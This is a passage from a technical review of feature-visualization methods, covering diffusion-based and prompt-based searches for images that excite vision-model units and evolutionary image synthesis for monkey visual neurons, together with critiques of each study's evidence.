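The averages for the four people come from their individual scores. The paper's summary gives averages of 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the first three people alone. Including the fourth person puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer but leaves EnergyDPS first. All four people put EnergyDPS first, but by very different margins. One person gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02, while another gave them 2.90 and 2.77.

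These ratings measure legibility, or how easily a viewer can name a shared subject. Because activation was matched, they can't show that EnergyDPS is more faithful. Four clear pictures of tennis balls would score well whether the feature responded to balls, to yellow-green or to fuzzy texture. To test faithfulness, raters could use their descriptions to predict which new photographs activate the feature.

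The image-quality scores are even less informative about the unit. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which they rightly take as a sign that the prior matters. But 0.48 is still higher than either rival method's score, and NRQM only fell from 6.78 to 6.74. Most features of a general vision model presumably have little to do with faces, so a clearly unsuitable prior can still score well.

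Comparing kinds of unit is more helpful because it keeps the generator fixed. EnergyDPS made images for 100 random neurons and 100 learned features, and GPT-5.4 rated both sets. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24, and 74% of the features passed a threshold of 2.5, compared with 28% of the neurons. Zhou and colleagues conclude that single neurons often mix several concepts. The result also shows that the diffusion model doesn't give every unit's image a clear subject, so at least some of the clarity comes from the features.

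Another experiment shows that very different images can excite a feature about equally. Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with both a feature and CLIP's measure of how well the image matched a description of a great white shark. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the match with the description rose from 4 to 41 and the subject changed markedly. They warn against adding a second goal to the search because it can take over. Without a second goal, the diffusion model in EnergyDPS determines the content that the feature does not.

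Guidance moves the images far from the model's ordinary output. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 images at each of several guidance strengths and measured their distance from unguided images. Two unguided sets were 0.32 apart, while guided sets were 29.7 away at an average activation of 6.2 and 64.7 away at an average of 16.2. Their method took 96 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

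### Features inside a diffusion model

The unit can also belong to the diffusion model itself. Researchers often study such features by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to a layer's activations while the model generates an image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* argues that steering shows what an active feature causes in the rest of the generation, but not what activates it, and these might be different things.

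To find what activates a feature, the paper's method optimizes the compressed image that Stable Diffusion works on. It picks the denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the strongest and runs a separate optimization for each. Each step is designed for a certain amount of noise, so the method can add that amount of fresh noise before every update. Adding noise improved the results for some features and worsened them for others.

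Optimizing for one feature produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, across different random seeds and denoising steps. The training images that activated the feature shared a diagonal composition but no common object or texture, so the pattern would have been hard to spot from those images alone. Steering the same feature gave greyish strokes with no consistent diagonal. The search starts from a steered image, so the diagonal must have appeared during the optimization.

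Without that starting image, however, every search in the tuning experiments collapsed into noise. For a feature that responds to human figures, the search found figures at two of the three denoising steps tested, but at the third it returned plain images resembling the steered ones it had started from. The highest activation at that step was 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best step, so in this case the low activation revealed the failure. All of these judgements were made by eye, on one layer of one model.

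## Searching over prompts instead of pixels or codes

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture, so descriptions can also be searched for ones whose images excite a unit. The model stays fixed, and the search changes only its *conditioning*, the numbers that determine what it draws. In Stable Diffusion these numbers come from CLIP's text encoder, which looks up a vector for each word or word fragment (a *token*) and combines the vectors into an encoding of the whole prompt. DiG-IN optimizes such encodings together with the starting noise to get one particular image. DiffExplainer and DEXTER instead look for a prompt that works with any starting noise.

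### DiffExplainer and its unreadable prompts

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, optimize the token vectors directly. In the simplest version there is just one adjustable vector t, and the search looks for

the t that maximizes the average of a(G(t, n)) over random starting noise n

where G is the text-to-image model. For a class output, the search maximizes the logarithm of the class's probability. There is no penalty R, because the text-to-image model already serves as the prior.

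Each update draws fresh noise, generates an image from it, and backpropagates the gradient from the unit through the denoising steps to t. If the noise stayed the same, t would overfit to it and no longer produce varied images. Using a diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps keeps the computation manageable.

Part of the prompt can be ordinary text. For example, putting "A texture of" before the vector directs the search toward textures that excite the unit. But the vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, so people still have to interpret the pictures.

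For CaffeNet's "bee" output, the search produced flowers with no bee, while DGN-AM produced bees. For "flagpole", the search produced the US flag. Pennisi and colleagues argue that DGN-AM's generator is confined to the images it was trained on and so may hide such biases. The flowers are useful evidence of a bias because there is no bee in the image to explain the activation, whereas grass shown under a lawn mower may contribute nothing to it. But the flowers don't show that DGN-AM's bees are misleading. The output may also respond to bees, perhaps more strongly, and Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that their search sometimes gets stuck, depending on the random seed.

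### Sorting neurons into core and spurious

Pennisi and colleagues also tried to detect spurious features automatically. Their benchmark was Salient ImageNet, for which Singla and Feizi had people label a robust classifier's five most important neurons for each class as core (responding to the object) or spurious.

DiffExplainer generates ten images for each neuron, and a segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the class object. The neuron counts as core if the object fills a large enough share of the images on average. The search maximizes both the neuron's activation and the class's log-probability, because a neuron may contribute to several classes and its images might otherwise show the wrong object.

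On 90 classes, the method agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time for animals and other living things when all five of a class's neurons had the same label. For classes with a mixture of core and spurious neurons, agreement fell to about 50%. Pennisi and colleagues attribute this drop to the human labels, which were based on heat maps that often cover several things at once.

Another possible cause is the class term in the search, which is the same for all five neurons of a class and so may pull their images towards the same content. The test had equal numbers of classes with one, two, three and four spurious neurons. A method that gave all five neurons of a class the same label, without regard to which label was more common, would score 50% on these classes but could still do very well on the uniform ones. The results therefore give little reason to think that DiffExplainer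 can tell one neuron of a class from another.

Planting a bias in the training data avoids the problem of doubtful labels. Pennisi and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate age from faces, using photographs in which each age range came from a single ethnic group. The generated faces showed both the ages and the ethnicities paired with them. This is encouraging, but they judged the faces by eye and planted an extreme bias.

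### DEXTER's readable words

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to real words. They start with a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", which has up to six blanks, and let BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, complete it. BERT stays frozen, and the search adjusts only one vector of 768 numbers placed in front of the sentence. Each update has five parts:

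1. BERT scores all 30,522 entries in its vocabulary for each blank.
2. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The choice is a single word, but the backward pass treats it as a smooth function, so a gradient can get through.
3. A lookup table converts each word into the corresponding CLIP token. Words that CLIP lacks become a vector of zeros, which makes them useless to the search.
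4. Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed sentence.
5. The classifier processes the image, and the gradient of the loss flows all the way back to the vector in front of the sentence.

The loss is −a for a hidden unit with activation a, and −log p for a class with probability p, as in PPGN. On its own, this loss barely worked, because the gradient that reached the vector was too small. DEXTER therefore keeps a record of the word that has done best so far in each blank, and adds a second loss:

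total loss = activation loss − Σ log s(best word so far)

where s is the probability that BERT gives to that word and the sum runs over the blanks. To prevent a lucky image from promoting a bad word, DEXTER averages each word's loss over all the times it has come up.

With six blanks, the second loss raised the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class from 11.8% to 75.4%. This suggests that the search relies heavily on trying words and retaining those that worked. In one run for "patio", the best word changed from "head" and "book" through "tree", "window" and "house" to "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio".

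To produce a written explanation, DEXTER collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini describes each in one sentence. A second copy of GPT-4o mini then receives the class name and the 50 descriptions, and writes a report on which attributes the classifier uses and whether it is biased. Because this second copy receives no descriptions of images that failed to activate the class, it can identify what the 50 images have in common, but not which of those shared features affected the classifier's output.

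### What the words revealed

Carnemolla and colleagues compared four ways of writing prompts for 30 ImageNet classes. In half the classes, the five most important neurons were all spurious according to Salient ImageNet, and in the other half they were all core. They generated 100 images per class and counted how many a robust classifier assigned to the right class.

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
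|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% |

The search adds almost nothing to the class name for core classes, but for spurious classes such as "snorkel" it finds context that the name alone doesn't reliably produce. The comparison puts DiffExplainer at a disadvantage because it used captions in place of DiffExplainer's optimized vectors.

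A clearer result came from Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Carnemolla and colleagues ran a one-word search four times for each class, excluding the words already found. For water birds it returned "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", and for land birds "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". None of these words names a bird. The search used no photographs from the dataset, so the background bias must have come through the classifier.

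Carnemolla and colleagues also used the words to sort the training photographs into those with typical and atypical backgrounds, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5%, about the same as with the true group labels (89.9%).

The written reports were less precise. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. GPT-4o mini identified both imbalances, and it reported no significant bias in the younger class of a classifier trained on balanced data. But for the biased classifier it also reported preferences for certain skin tones and idealized facial features, which the researchers had not deliberately introduced. These might be real biases of the classifier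 or features common in the faces Stable Diffusion generates. Human raters gave the reports an average of 4 out of 5, but they knew which bias to look for.

### The prompt bottleneck

Zhou and colleagues object that a search over prompts covers only the images that some prompt can produce. They call this the *prompt information bottleneck*, and the proof needs only the quantities that defined the tilted distribution q_β. Suppose a prompt produces a distribution of images q with an average activation of at least m, the average under q_β. Then

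KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

where p is the generator's approximation to natural images. So the images from the prompt are further from natural images than the tilted distribution is, by at least their own distance from the tilted distribution. If a unit detects something that words can't express, every prompt will be far from q_β and the extra distance will be large.

The inequality is correct, but it applies to any restricted set of distributions, including the images that a GAN can produce, and it doesn't give the size of the gap. The gap also isn't always a fault. For the stripe unit, images with stripes but no extra hooves were more faithful than the tilted distribution, even though they were further from natural images. A prompt can specify unusual combinations, which helps when the aim is to separate features that normally occur together.

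The experimental evidence for the bottleneck is thin. When Zhou and colleagues ran DEXTER on a learned feature of DINOv3, its best image reached an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods. They say DEXTER often failed this way, but they report the activation for only this feature. They also describe the feature as responding to wing-like patterns, so it seems that words can describe it at least roughly, and the search may have failed to find the word "wing". Generating images with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "wings" and measuring the feature's activation on them would help to settle this.

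Continuous prompts did much better. On the wing feature, DiffExplainer reached 16.5, slightly more than the 15.8 of EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues' own method. Averaged over 100 features, it came close to EnergyDPS, although raters found DiffExplainer's images less clear. Optimized vectors can therefore strongly activate features that DEXTER's words do not. In a user study by Carnemolla and colleagues, participants compared generated images with the part of a photograph that a neuron responded to. They more often matched DEXTER's images by meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, texture or colour.

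A defender of readable prompts could reply that DEXTER's template covers a very small part of language. A paragraph can describe a glossy dark sphere with a highlight in its upper left, which is too much detail for six words. The defender could also argue that failures are easy to notice because the activation stays low.

### Verbal hypotheses about monkey neurons

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested paragraph-length descriptions on 438 neurons in macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 neurons in V4, an intermediate area.

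Earlier experiments had recorded these neurons while monkeys looked at natural images, and researchers had fitted an encoding model, or "digital twin", to the recordings. Those recordings are the only measured responses in the study. Lad and colleagues used the digital twin to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and Gemini 3.0 Pro described the 15 photographs with the highest predictions. Gemini used only these descriptions to write a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to, including what can vary without affecting the response. Its instructions were to use visual terms instead of categories, such as "a thin curved metallic edge" instead of "a tool".

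To test a hypothesis, Gemini turned it into 15 different prompts, and the text-to-image model Imagen 4 generated one image from each. The digital twin then predicted the neuron's response to each image. The images were not shown to a monkey, so a success means only that the description matches the model of the neuron. Each hypothesis came from a single pass, so its wording was not optimized.

Many V1 neurons respond only to edges at a particular angle, and a text-to-image model can't reliably draw an edge at, say, 35°. Lad and colleagues therefore made copies of each generated image, rotated them through the full circle, shifted and resized them slightly, and kept the copy with the highest predicted response. They did the same for V4 for consistency. For neurons with high baseline activity, they also tested hypotheses about what suppresses the response, keeping the copy with the lowest predicted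 response. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed each threshold, measured against the predicted responses to ImageNet, with unrelated photographs as a baseline.

| Threshold | V4, hypothesis | V4, unrelated | V1, hypothesis | V1, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.8 | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| Above 99th percentile | 84.4 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| Below 5th percentile | 97.6 | 13.3 | 56.6 | 23.5 |
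| Below 1st percentile | 78.9 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because Lad and colleagues count a neuron as a success if its *best* generated image passes. By chance, the best of 15 unrelated photographs would pass the 95th percentile for about 54% of neurons, even without rotation, and the 99th for about 14%. The published baselines are far lower, so they can't come from the best of 15 photographs. By this estimate, the 56.6% for suppression in V1 is barely better than chance. The results for the 99th and 1st percentiles are more reliable evidence because they remain well above chance.

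The rotations also weaken the test for V1. The preferred angle is one of the most important facts about a V1 neuron, and the search over rotations supplies it, so a hypothesis with the wrong angle could pass as easily as one with the right angle.

Some results fit the idea of a bottleneck. Lad and colleagues measured whether neurons with similar responses to their top photographs also had similar responses to the images generated from their hypotheses. The correlation was 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1, where the important features are angles and spacings that ordinary language rarely specifies. The V4 results leave out about half the recorded neurons because the digital twin did not predict their responses well enough.

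### Testing a description when the generator adds scenery

A verbal hypothesis can be tested on images that played no part in producing it. To test whether a classifier recognizes snorkels partly by the sea around them, for example, a researcher can prompt for a snorkel on a kitchen table and for an empty stretch of sea, then compare the activations. They can repeat the test with another text-to-image model or with real photographs. An optimized vector is much harder to use this way because it works only with the text encoder and image model it was made for.

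For each of their 30 reports, Carnemolla and colleagues added the most important visual cue to a prompt with the class name and generated 100 new images. The share that the classifier recognized rose from 64.7% to 81.1% on average. It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven that were already at 100%, and fell for three. The clear failure was "rifle", where adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 percentage points.

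The rise shows that most cues help, but not that the classifier responds to the cues themselves, because adding words to the prompt changes the whole image. For example, mentioning a person's legs might make Stable Diffusion draw a miniskirt more clearly and from closer up. Adding an equally long but irrelevant phrase would have been a useful control.

The lawn-mower problem arises here too, since a prompt for a dog sled usually also produces snow, dogs and trees. Carnemolla and colleagues tried to rule out such influences by starting some searches from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final images were recognized about as often as before, 76.8% of the time compared with 75.4%. This shows that the search can recover from a bad start, but it doesn't address the scenery, because Stable Diffusion associates the same things with a dog sled whichever word the search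 begins with.

Lad and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for prompts that vary the object, material and setting, so that the feature doesn't always appear with the same background. This would help more if all 15 images had to excite the neuron. Because only the best one counts, a prompt can still score well if a single image has the right scenery.

Lad and colleagues also worry that overlapping training data may make their hypotheses look better than they are. The photographs they screened came from ImageNet, which overlaps heavily with the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the network inside the V4 digital twin. Features that are common in ImageNet may therefore be easy to describe, easy to draw and easy for the digital twin to detect. This can't explain the whole result, because the unrelated photographs pass through the same digital twin and rarely excite the neurons. Lad and colleagues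 propose measuring how much it does explain by repeating the test with artworks or scientific images, and with digital twins built on networks trained on different pictures.

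## Evolving images for living neurons without gradients

Lad and colleagues tested their images on a digital twin, so they could try as many as they liked. An experimenter recording from an electrode in a monkey's visual cortex can try far fewer. The recording also provides no gradient, because backpropagation requires the strength of every connection between the image and the neuron, and nobody knows these strengths for a brain. The experimenter gets only a spike count after each image.

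A neuron's spike count is a noisy measure of its response to an image. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, counted spikes over 130 milliseconds. A neuron that fires at 100 spikes per second produces about 13 spikes in that time. If the spikes arrive at random, the count for the same image varies with a standard deviation of about 3.6.

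Time is also limited. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, report that an experiment usually allows 1,000 to 3,000 images in 20 to 40 minutes. Changing each of the 4,096 numbers in a code in turn, to test its effect on the response, would take more images than that before the search made its first step.

A genetic algorithm needs no gradient and can work with noisy scores. Charles Connor's laboratory had already used one to evolve three-dimensional shapes for neurons in monkeys. Ponce and colleagues evolved the fc6 codes of the DeePSim generator instead of shapes.

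### One evolution from start to finish

An *evolution* is one closed-loop run in which measured responses guide the search over codes. With Ponce and colleagues' settings, it goes as follows:

1. The run starts with 40 codes, which the researchers have fitted to grey textures.
2. The generator turns each code into an image. The monkey keeps its eyes on a spot for drops of juice or water while the screen shows each image for 100 milliseconds, covering the part of the visual field to which the neuron responds (its *receptive field*). A blank screen follows for 100 to 200 milliseconds.
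3. Each code's score is the firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after its image appears, minus the rate in the first 60 milliseconds, before the image can have had much effect.
4. The ten codes with the highest scores go into the next generation unchanged.
5. The algorithm makes 30 new codes from pairs of parents. High-scoring codes are more likely to become parents, but only moderately: a code two standard deviations above the average is 2.7 times as likely as an average one. The new code takes about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and the rest from the other. Each number then has a one in four chance of a random change.
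6. The 40 codes of the new generation go back to step 2.

The ten surviving codes get a new score in every generation, so a code that survived because of a chance burst of spikes will probably drop out. A run lasted up to 250 generations, or one to three hours. Ponce and colleagues included 40 reference images in each generation, such as faces, body parts and places, to check whether the neuron's general responsiveness was drifting.

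Later experiments mostly use the *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy*, or CMA-ES. Instead of breeding pairs of codes, it samples each generation from a Gaussian cloud around a central code m:

z_i = m + σ · n_i

Here σ is the step size and n_i is random noise with covariance C. After measuring the responses, CMA-ES ranks the codes from best to worst and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones:

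m_new = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The weights fall with rank, so one unusually high spike count can't dominate the average. CMA-ES also adjusts σ based on how far the centre has moved over the last few steps, and it is supposed to stretch C along directions that have raised the response.

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary search to change the wording of video prompts instead of codes, and scores the videos with an encoding model of the human brain, so the search needs no live recordings.

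### Why a compact code matters

A simple calculation shows how a few thousand noisy scores can replace a gradient. Suppose the response rises linearly with the code, and the direction of fastest increase is g, a vector of length 1. The search adds random noise n_i to the code N times, measures the change in response g·n_i each time, and averages the noise vectors weighted by those changes:

ĝ = (1/N) · Σ (g·n_i) n_i

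On average, this estimate equals g. But it also has a random error with a variance of about 1/N in each of the d dimensions of the code, so the squared length of the total error is about d/N. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is then roughly

1/√(1 + d/N)

where 1 means perfect agreement. With 3,000 images, this gives 0.65 for a code of 4,096 numbers and 0.12 for the 196,608 values in a 256 by 256 pixel colour image. If the neuron's noise is as large as the changes the search is trying to measure, the figures fall to 0.52 and 0.09. A real search moves as it goes, and the best direction moves with it, so these figures are optimistic for both, but the advantage of the shorter code is large.

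The effective number of dimensions is smaller still. Wang and Ponce found that the generator's image changes far more along some directions in the space of codes than along others, and they focused on the 800 strongest. An error along most of the remaining directions would hardly be visible, so it can't do much harm.

For comparison, Xiao and Kreiman ran the genetic algorithm directly on pixels. This worked poorly for most of the network layers they tested, but it did as well as using a generator for units in CaffeNet's second layer, which respond to small, simple patterns.

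### What evolved in monkeys

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 evolutions in six monkeys. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway where many neurons respond to complex objects such as faces. Some electrodes picked up a single neuron and others a small group. The response to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 runs, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. Responses to the reference images changed by −11 to 9 spikes per second, so a general increase in the neurons' activity does not explain the rise.

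The highest response to an evolved image was significantly greater than the highest response to a reference image in 24 of the 46 runs and significantly smaller in one. The other 21 runs showed no significant difference. This comparison somewhat favours the evolved images because it uses responses to single presentations. By the end of a run almost every evolved image drives the neuron well, and any of them may coincide with a chance burst of spikes, while the best reference image appears at most once per generation.

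Average responses avoid this problem. In follow-up tests in three monkeys, Ponce and colleagues measured neurons' responses to the whole final generation, shown together with natural photographs that resembled the best evolved image. The evolved images got the highest average response, but the photographs were chosen for resemblance and may not have been the ones that drive the neuron most strongly.

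Ponce and colleagues studied one IT neuron, Ri-10, in particular detail. On three separate days, its evolutions ended with a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, round, pink or brown region with several dark spots. The three images were similar but not identical. Two days after one of these runs, they showed the neuron 2,550 natural images. Of the ten that drew the strongest responses, half showed the head and torso of a monkey, which the evolved object vaguely resembles.

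Other sites gave simpler results. One repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background, another a tan area with two large black dots side by side, and another a small black square.

The exception was a site in a monkey called Ge, which responded best to photographs of a person who looked after the animals every day, wearing a protective mask and gown. These photographs evoked only four more spikes per second than the evolved images, which somewhat resembled the same person. This person was presumably not in the ImageNet photographs used to train the generator, so the search can approximate at least some things outside the training set.

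To check the method against something already known, Ponce and colleagues also ran six evolutions in V1 of a seventh monkey, where they measured each site's preferred angle with ordinary striped patterns. The angles in the part of the evolved image within the receptive field had an average correlation of 0.59 with these preferences, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the data. This is good evidence that the angles in the evolved images come from the neurons. The comparison covers only angles, so the shapes around the receptive field could still come from the generator.

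### Tests on artificial units

Ponce and colleagues call their method XDream. Xiao and Kreiman then tested it on artificial units, which do not fatigue and can process all 1.4 million ImageNet photographs for comparison.

Searching through photographs was inefficient. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" output, the best of 10,000 random photographs had an activation of 30.67, less than half of what an evolutionary run reached with the same number of images. The best activation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of random photographs, so a somewhat larger collection would have made little difference.

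The starting point of the search has little effect on the final activation. Xiao and Kreiman repeated their evolutions from ten different sets of random codes, and the final activation typically varied by less than 10%. Starting from the 20 photographs that activated a unit most gave slightly higher activations in the higher layers, and starting from the 20 that activated it least did no worse than starting from random codes.

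The final images differed, however. Xiao and Kreiman took pairs of evolved images for the same unit and blended their codes to generate intermediate images. In CaffeNet's last layers, the image halfway between the two activated the unit less than either. The images that excite such a unit may therefore form separate groups, or one group with a complicated shape, and a single evolution finds only one of these images.

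Xiao and Kreiman also made the units noisy, with random spike counts like those of neurons. Even when a good image produced only five spikes on average, the evolved images activated around half of the units more strongly than any ImageNet photograph did, in every layer except the output layer.

Generators trained to invert CaffeNet's first three layers reached lower activations than those trained to invert higher layers, which performed about equally well. The exception was when the target was a unit in the second layer, where almost any generator worked. Activation therefore gives little reason to prefer one higher-layer generator over another, although their images may look different.

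These generators all belong to one family, trained on CaffeNet's features. Xiao and Kreiman note that these features resemble those of other networks and, to some extent, those of the monkey's visual system, which may make this family unusually suitable. They left other kinds of generators, such as BigGAN, for later work.

### Choosing an optimizer

Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate a gradient from small random changes to the code. Without noise, both did better than the genetic algorithm in higher layers and worse in lower ones. With noise, the genetic algorithm was at least as good in every layer, and the simpler gradient method often failed to find good images. That method relies on the difference between pairs of responses, and noise in the spike counts can easily be larger than the difference when it is small.

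Wang and Ponce compared a wider range of optimizers. They tested 12 on exciting units in two networks at three levels of noise, allowing each one 3,000 images. They scored each optimizer's activation as a share of the highest that any method found for the unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.70, a version with a simplified covariance 0.68, and random sampling 0.14. In a second test, CMA-ES reached activations 67% higher on average than the genetic algorithm did, though its lead shrank from 96% without noise to 46% with strong noise.

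Wang and Ponce then ran both algorithms on the same sites in V1, V4 and IT of two monkeys. In the 12 experiments where at least one algorithm raised the firing rate, CMA-ES ended 44% higher than the genetic algorithm, close to the advantage it had in the noisy simulations. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because they tuned the version of CMA-ES used in the monkeys but ran the genetic algorithm with the 2019 settings, which Ponce and colleagues had not extensively optimized.

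Covariance matrix adaptation, the feature that gives CMA-ES its name, contributed almost nothing. The algorithm adapts its covariance at a rate proportional to 1/d², where d is the number of dimensions, and this rate is tiny when d is 4,096. In the version used in monkeys, the widest direction of the sample cloud differed from the narrowest by less than 0.02% at the end of a run. Wang and Ponce instead credit the way the search narrows over time.

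This narrowing comes from the generator's geometry. Multiplying a code by a constant mainly changes the image's contrast, so the image's content depends mostly on the code's direction. Codes grow longer during a run, so a step of the same size turns them through a smaller angle. The average angle between two codes in a generation fell from 90° at the start to about 29° at the end. Wang and Ponce used these principles to design SphereCMA, an optimizer that keeps the length fixed and shrinks the angle on a schedule. It clearly beat the other versions on noise-free units, but not on noisy ones.

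The squared length of the code grows in proportion to the number of generations, as it would in a random walk, so contrast should rise even if the responses carry no information. Wang and Ponce note that images with higher contrast usually excite neurons more. Some of the increase in firing during an evolution may therefore come from contrast instead of content. Researchers could measure how much by guiding a run with random scores and recording the neuron's responses without using them.

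### Complexity along the visual pathway

Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, ran 252 evolutions with CMA-ES in two monkeys. The electrodes were at the border of V1 and V2 (the second visual area), in V4 and in IT. As reference images, the researchers used ones they already knew excited the site. Each table cell gives the figure for monkey A, then monkey B.

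| | V1/V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of evolutions | 29, 35 | 28, 30 | 70, 60 |
| Final images beat the first generation | 96.6%, 91.4% | 85.7%, 93.3% | 71.4%, 83.3% |
| Final images beat the reference images | 96.6%, 88.6% | 78.6%, 66.7% | 61.4%, 55.0% |
| Generations to half the maximum response | 10.5, 12.0 | 13.7, 14.6 | 17.5, 16.4 |

Evolutions took longer and failed more often in IT. Rose and colleagues attribute the slower progress to IT neurons' more specific preferences. Units in later layers of AlexNet also needed more generations. Some evolutions may also have failed because some IT neurons prefer images that the generator can't produce.

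The evolved images changed along the pathway roughly as expected from textbook descriptions. They often had black and white contours for V1/V2, more curves for V4, and shapes reminiscent of faces, bodies and fruit for IT. Rose and colleagues checked these impressions with groups of AlexNet units. Units that detect black and white stripes responded most to the V1/V2 images, and units that prefer curves responded most to the V4 images. Units that prefer faces responded most to the IT images, but this difference was not quite statistically significant in either monkey.

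Rose and colleagues also measured how complex the images were. They broke each image down into cosine waves and calculated the share of waves needed to rebuild it. A plain striped patch needs very few, and an aerial photograph of a city needs many.

| Images | Median complexity |
|---|---|
| Striped patches used in classic experiments | 0.001 |
| First generation of an evolution | 0.033 |
| Evolved for neurons | 0.161, 0.162 |
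| Evolved towards a random code, no neuron | 0.196, 0.204 |
| Evolved for AlexNet units | 0.209 |
| Evolved codes with their numbers shuffled | 0.224, 0.226 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.489 |

Rose and colleagues conclude that neurons prefer intermediate complexity, about that of a single object or part of one cut out from its background. Two control conditions help separate the neurons' effect from the generator's. Complexity rose about fivefold during a typical evolution, but it rose even more when the search headed for a random code with no neuron involved, so the increase alone is little evidence of what neurons prefer. The neurons' influence shows in the final images, which were about a fifth simpler than those from the searches without a neuron.

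The complexity of the evolved images did not differ systematically between the visual areas, but this doesn't mean that V1 and IT neurons prefer equally complex patterns. Most electrodes picked up several neurons at once. The images were also usually the same size in every area and often larger than the receptive fields, so much of an image evolved for V1 may have lain outside the region that most affected the neurons' responses.

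### Where monkeys look

In the same study, Rose and colleagues tested whether evolved images resemble things that monkeys choose to look at. The two monkeys freely viewed 5,223 photographs for one second each. The researchers cut out the patch around where each monkey first looked and measured how similar its fc6 features were to those of the evolved images. As a control, they used patches from the same positions in other photographs.

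For monkey A, the similarity between evolved images and viewed patches was 0.47, the highest of any combination. The similarity between images from shuffled codes and viewed patches was 0.44. Rose and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons encode features that matter to the animal's behaviour.

The control patches weaken this conclusion. Evolved images scored 0.42 on them and shuffled ones 0.39, the same difference of 0.03. In monkey B, both differences were 0.02. The evolved images were thus closer than shuffled ones to photographs in general, by about the same amount whether or not the monkey had looked at the patch. These figures don't show a specific link with gaze.

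The content of the images is better evidence. An object-classification network detected animals more often in viewed patches than in control patches, and more often in evolved images than in shuffled ones. It tended to label the shuffled images as plants, which Rose and colleagues treat as the generator's default. The same generator was used in both cases, so the shift from plants to animals must come from the neurons' responses.

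### Images without a name

Many evolved images excite a neuron more than any natural image in the experiment, but nobody can say what they depict. Ponce and colleagues suggest that the neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture that don't match any category of object. A neuron's response may keep increasing along some dimension beyond the range a monkey would normally encounter, in which case the image that excites it most would not look like a real object.

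Experiments without a generator support the idea that neurons prefer features with no name. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to photographs of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* examined neurons that prefer faces and also respond to objects that look like faces. Individual parts of the objects, such as dark holes or round shapes, explained most of this response, and these did not need to be arranged like a face.

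Separate evolutions for the same neuron also tend to produce similar images, while evolutions for different neurons produce different images from the same generator. One site yielded a black square and another a pink, spotted shape, which would be hard to explain if the images showed only what the generator produces easily.

But a strange-looking image is weak evidence that the neuron prefers something strange. The image evolved for CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" output unit is unrealistic, even though the unit represents a category with a name. If a researcher had recorded that unit in a monkey, they might have concluded from the image that it prefers a feature with no name.

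The codes are a likely cause of the images' strangeness. DGN-AM clips its codes so that they contain no negative numbers. CMA-ES samples from a Gaussian distribution, so when a search starts at zero, about half of the numbers in its first codes are negative, and the generator never received such codes in training. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that codes outside the training range may produce arbitrary images that resemble no object. They consider this an advantage because it lets the generator produce a wider range of images, but it also means that some of the strangeness may come from the generator.

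At least one feature of the evolved images certainly comes from the generator. Some of Ponce and colleagues' images contain a patch that always has the same shape and sits just right of centre. It appeared for different neurons and in some simulated evolutions, so they identified it as a fault of the generator and ignored it. This consistency made the patch easy to identify, but a bias towards certain textures or rounded outlines would be much harder to notice.

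Wang and Ponce's measurements suggest a subtler bias. Across 264 evolutions in two monkeys, the searches moved further along directions that change the generated image more, with a correlation of 0.32 within the 800 strongest directions. Wang and Ponce explain that a neuron can't respond to barely visible changes, so nothing guides the search along the weak directions. Their explanation is reasonable, but searches guided by pure noise from the same starting codes also showed a correlation of about 0.2, so the neurons strengthened a tendency that was already present without them.

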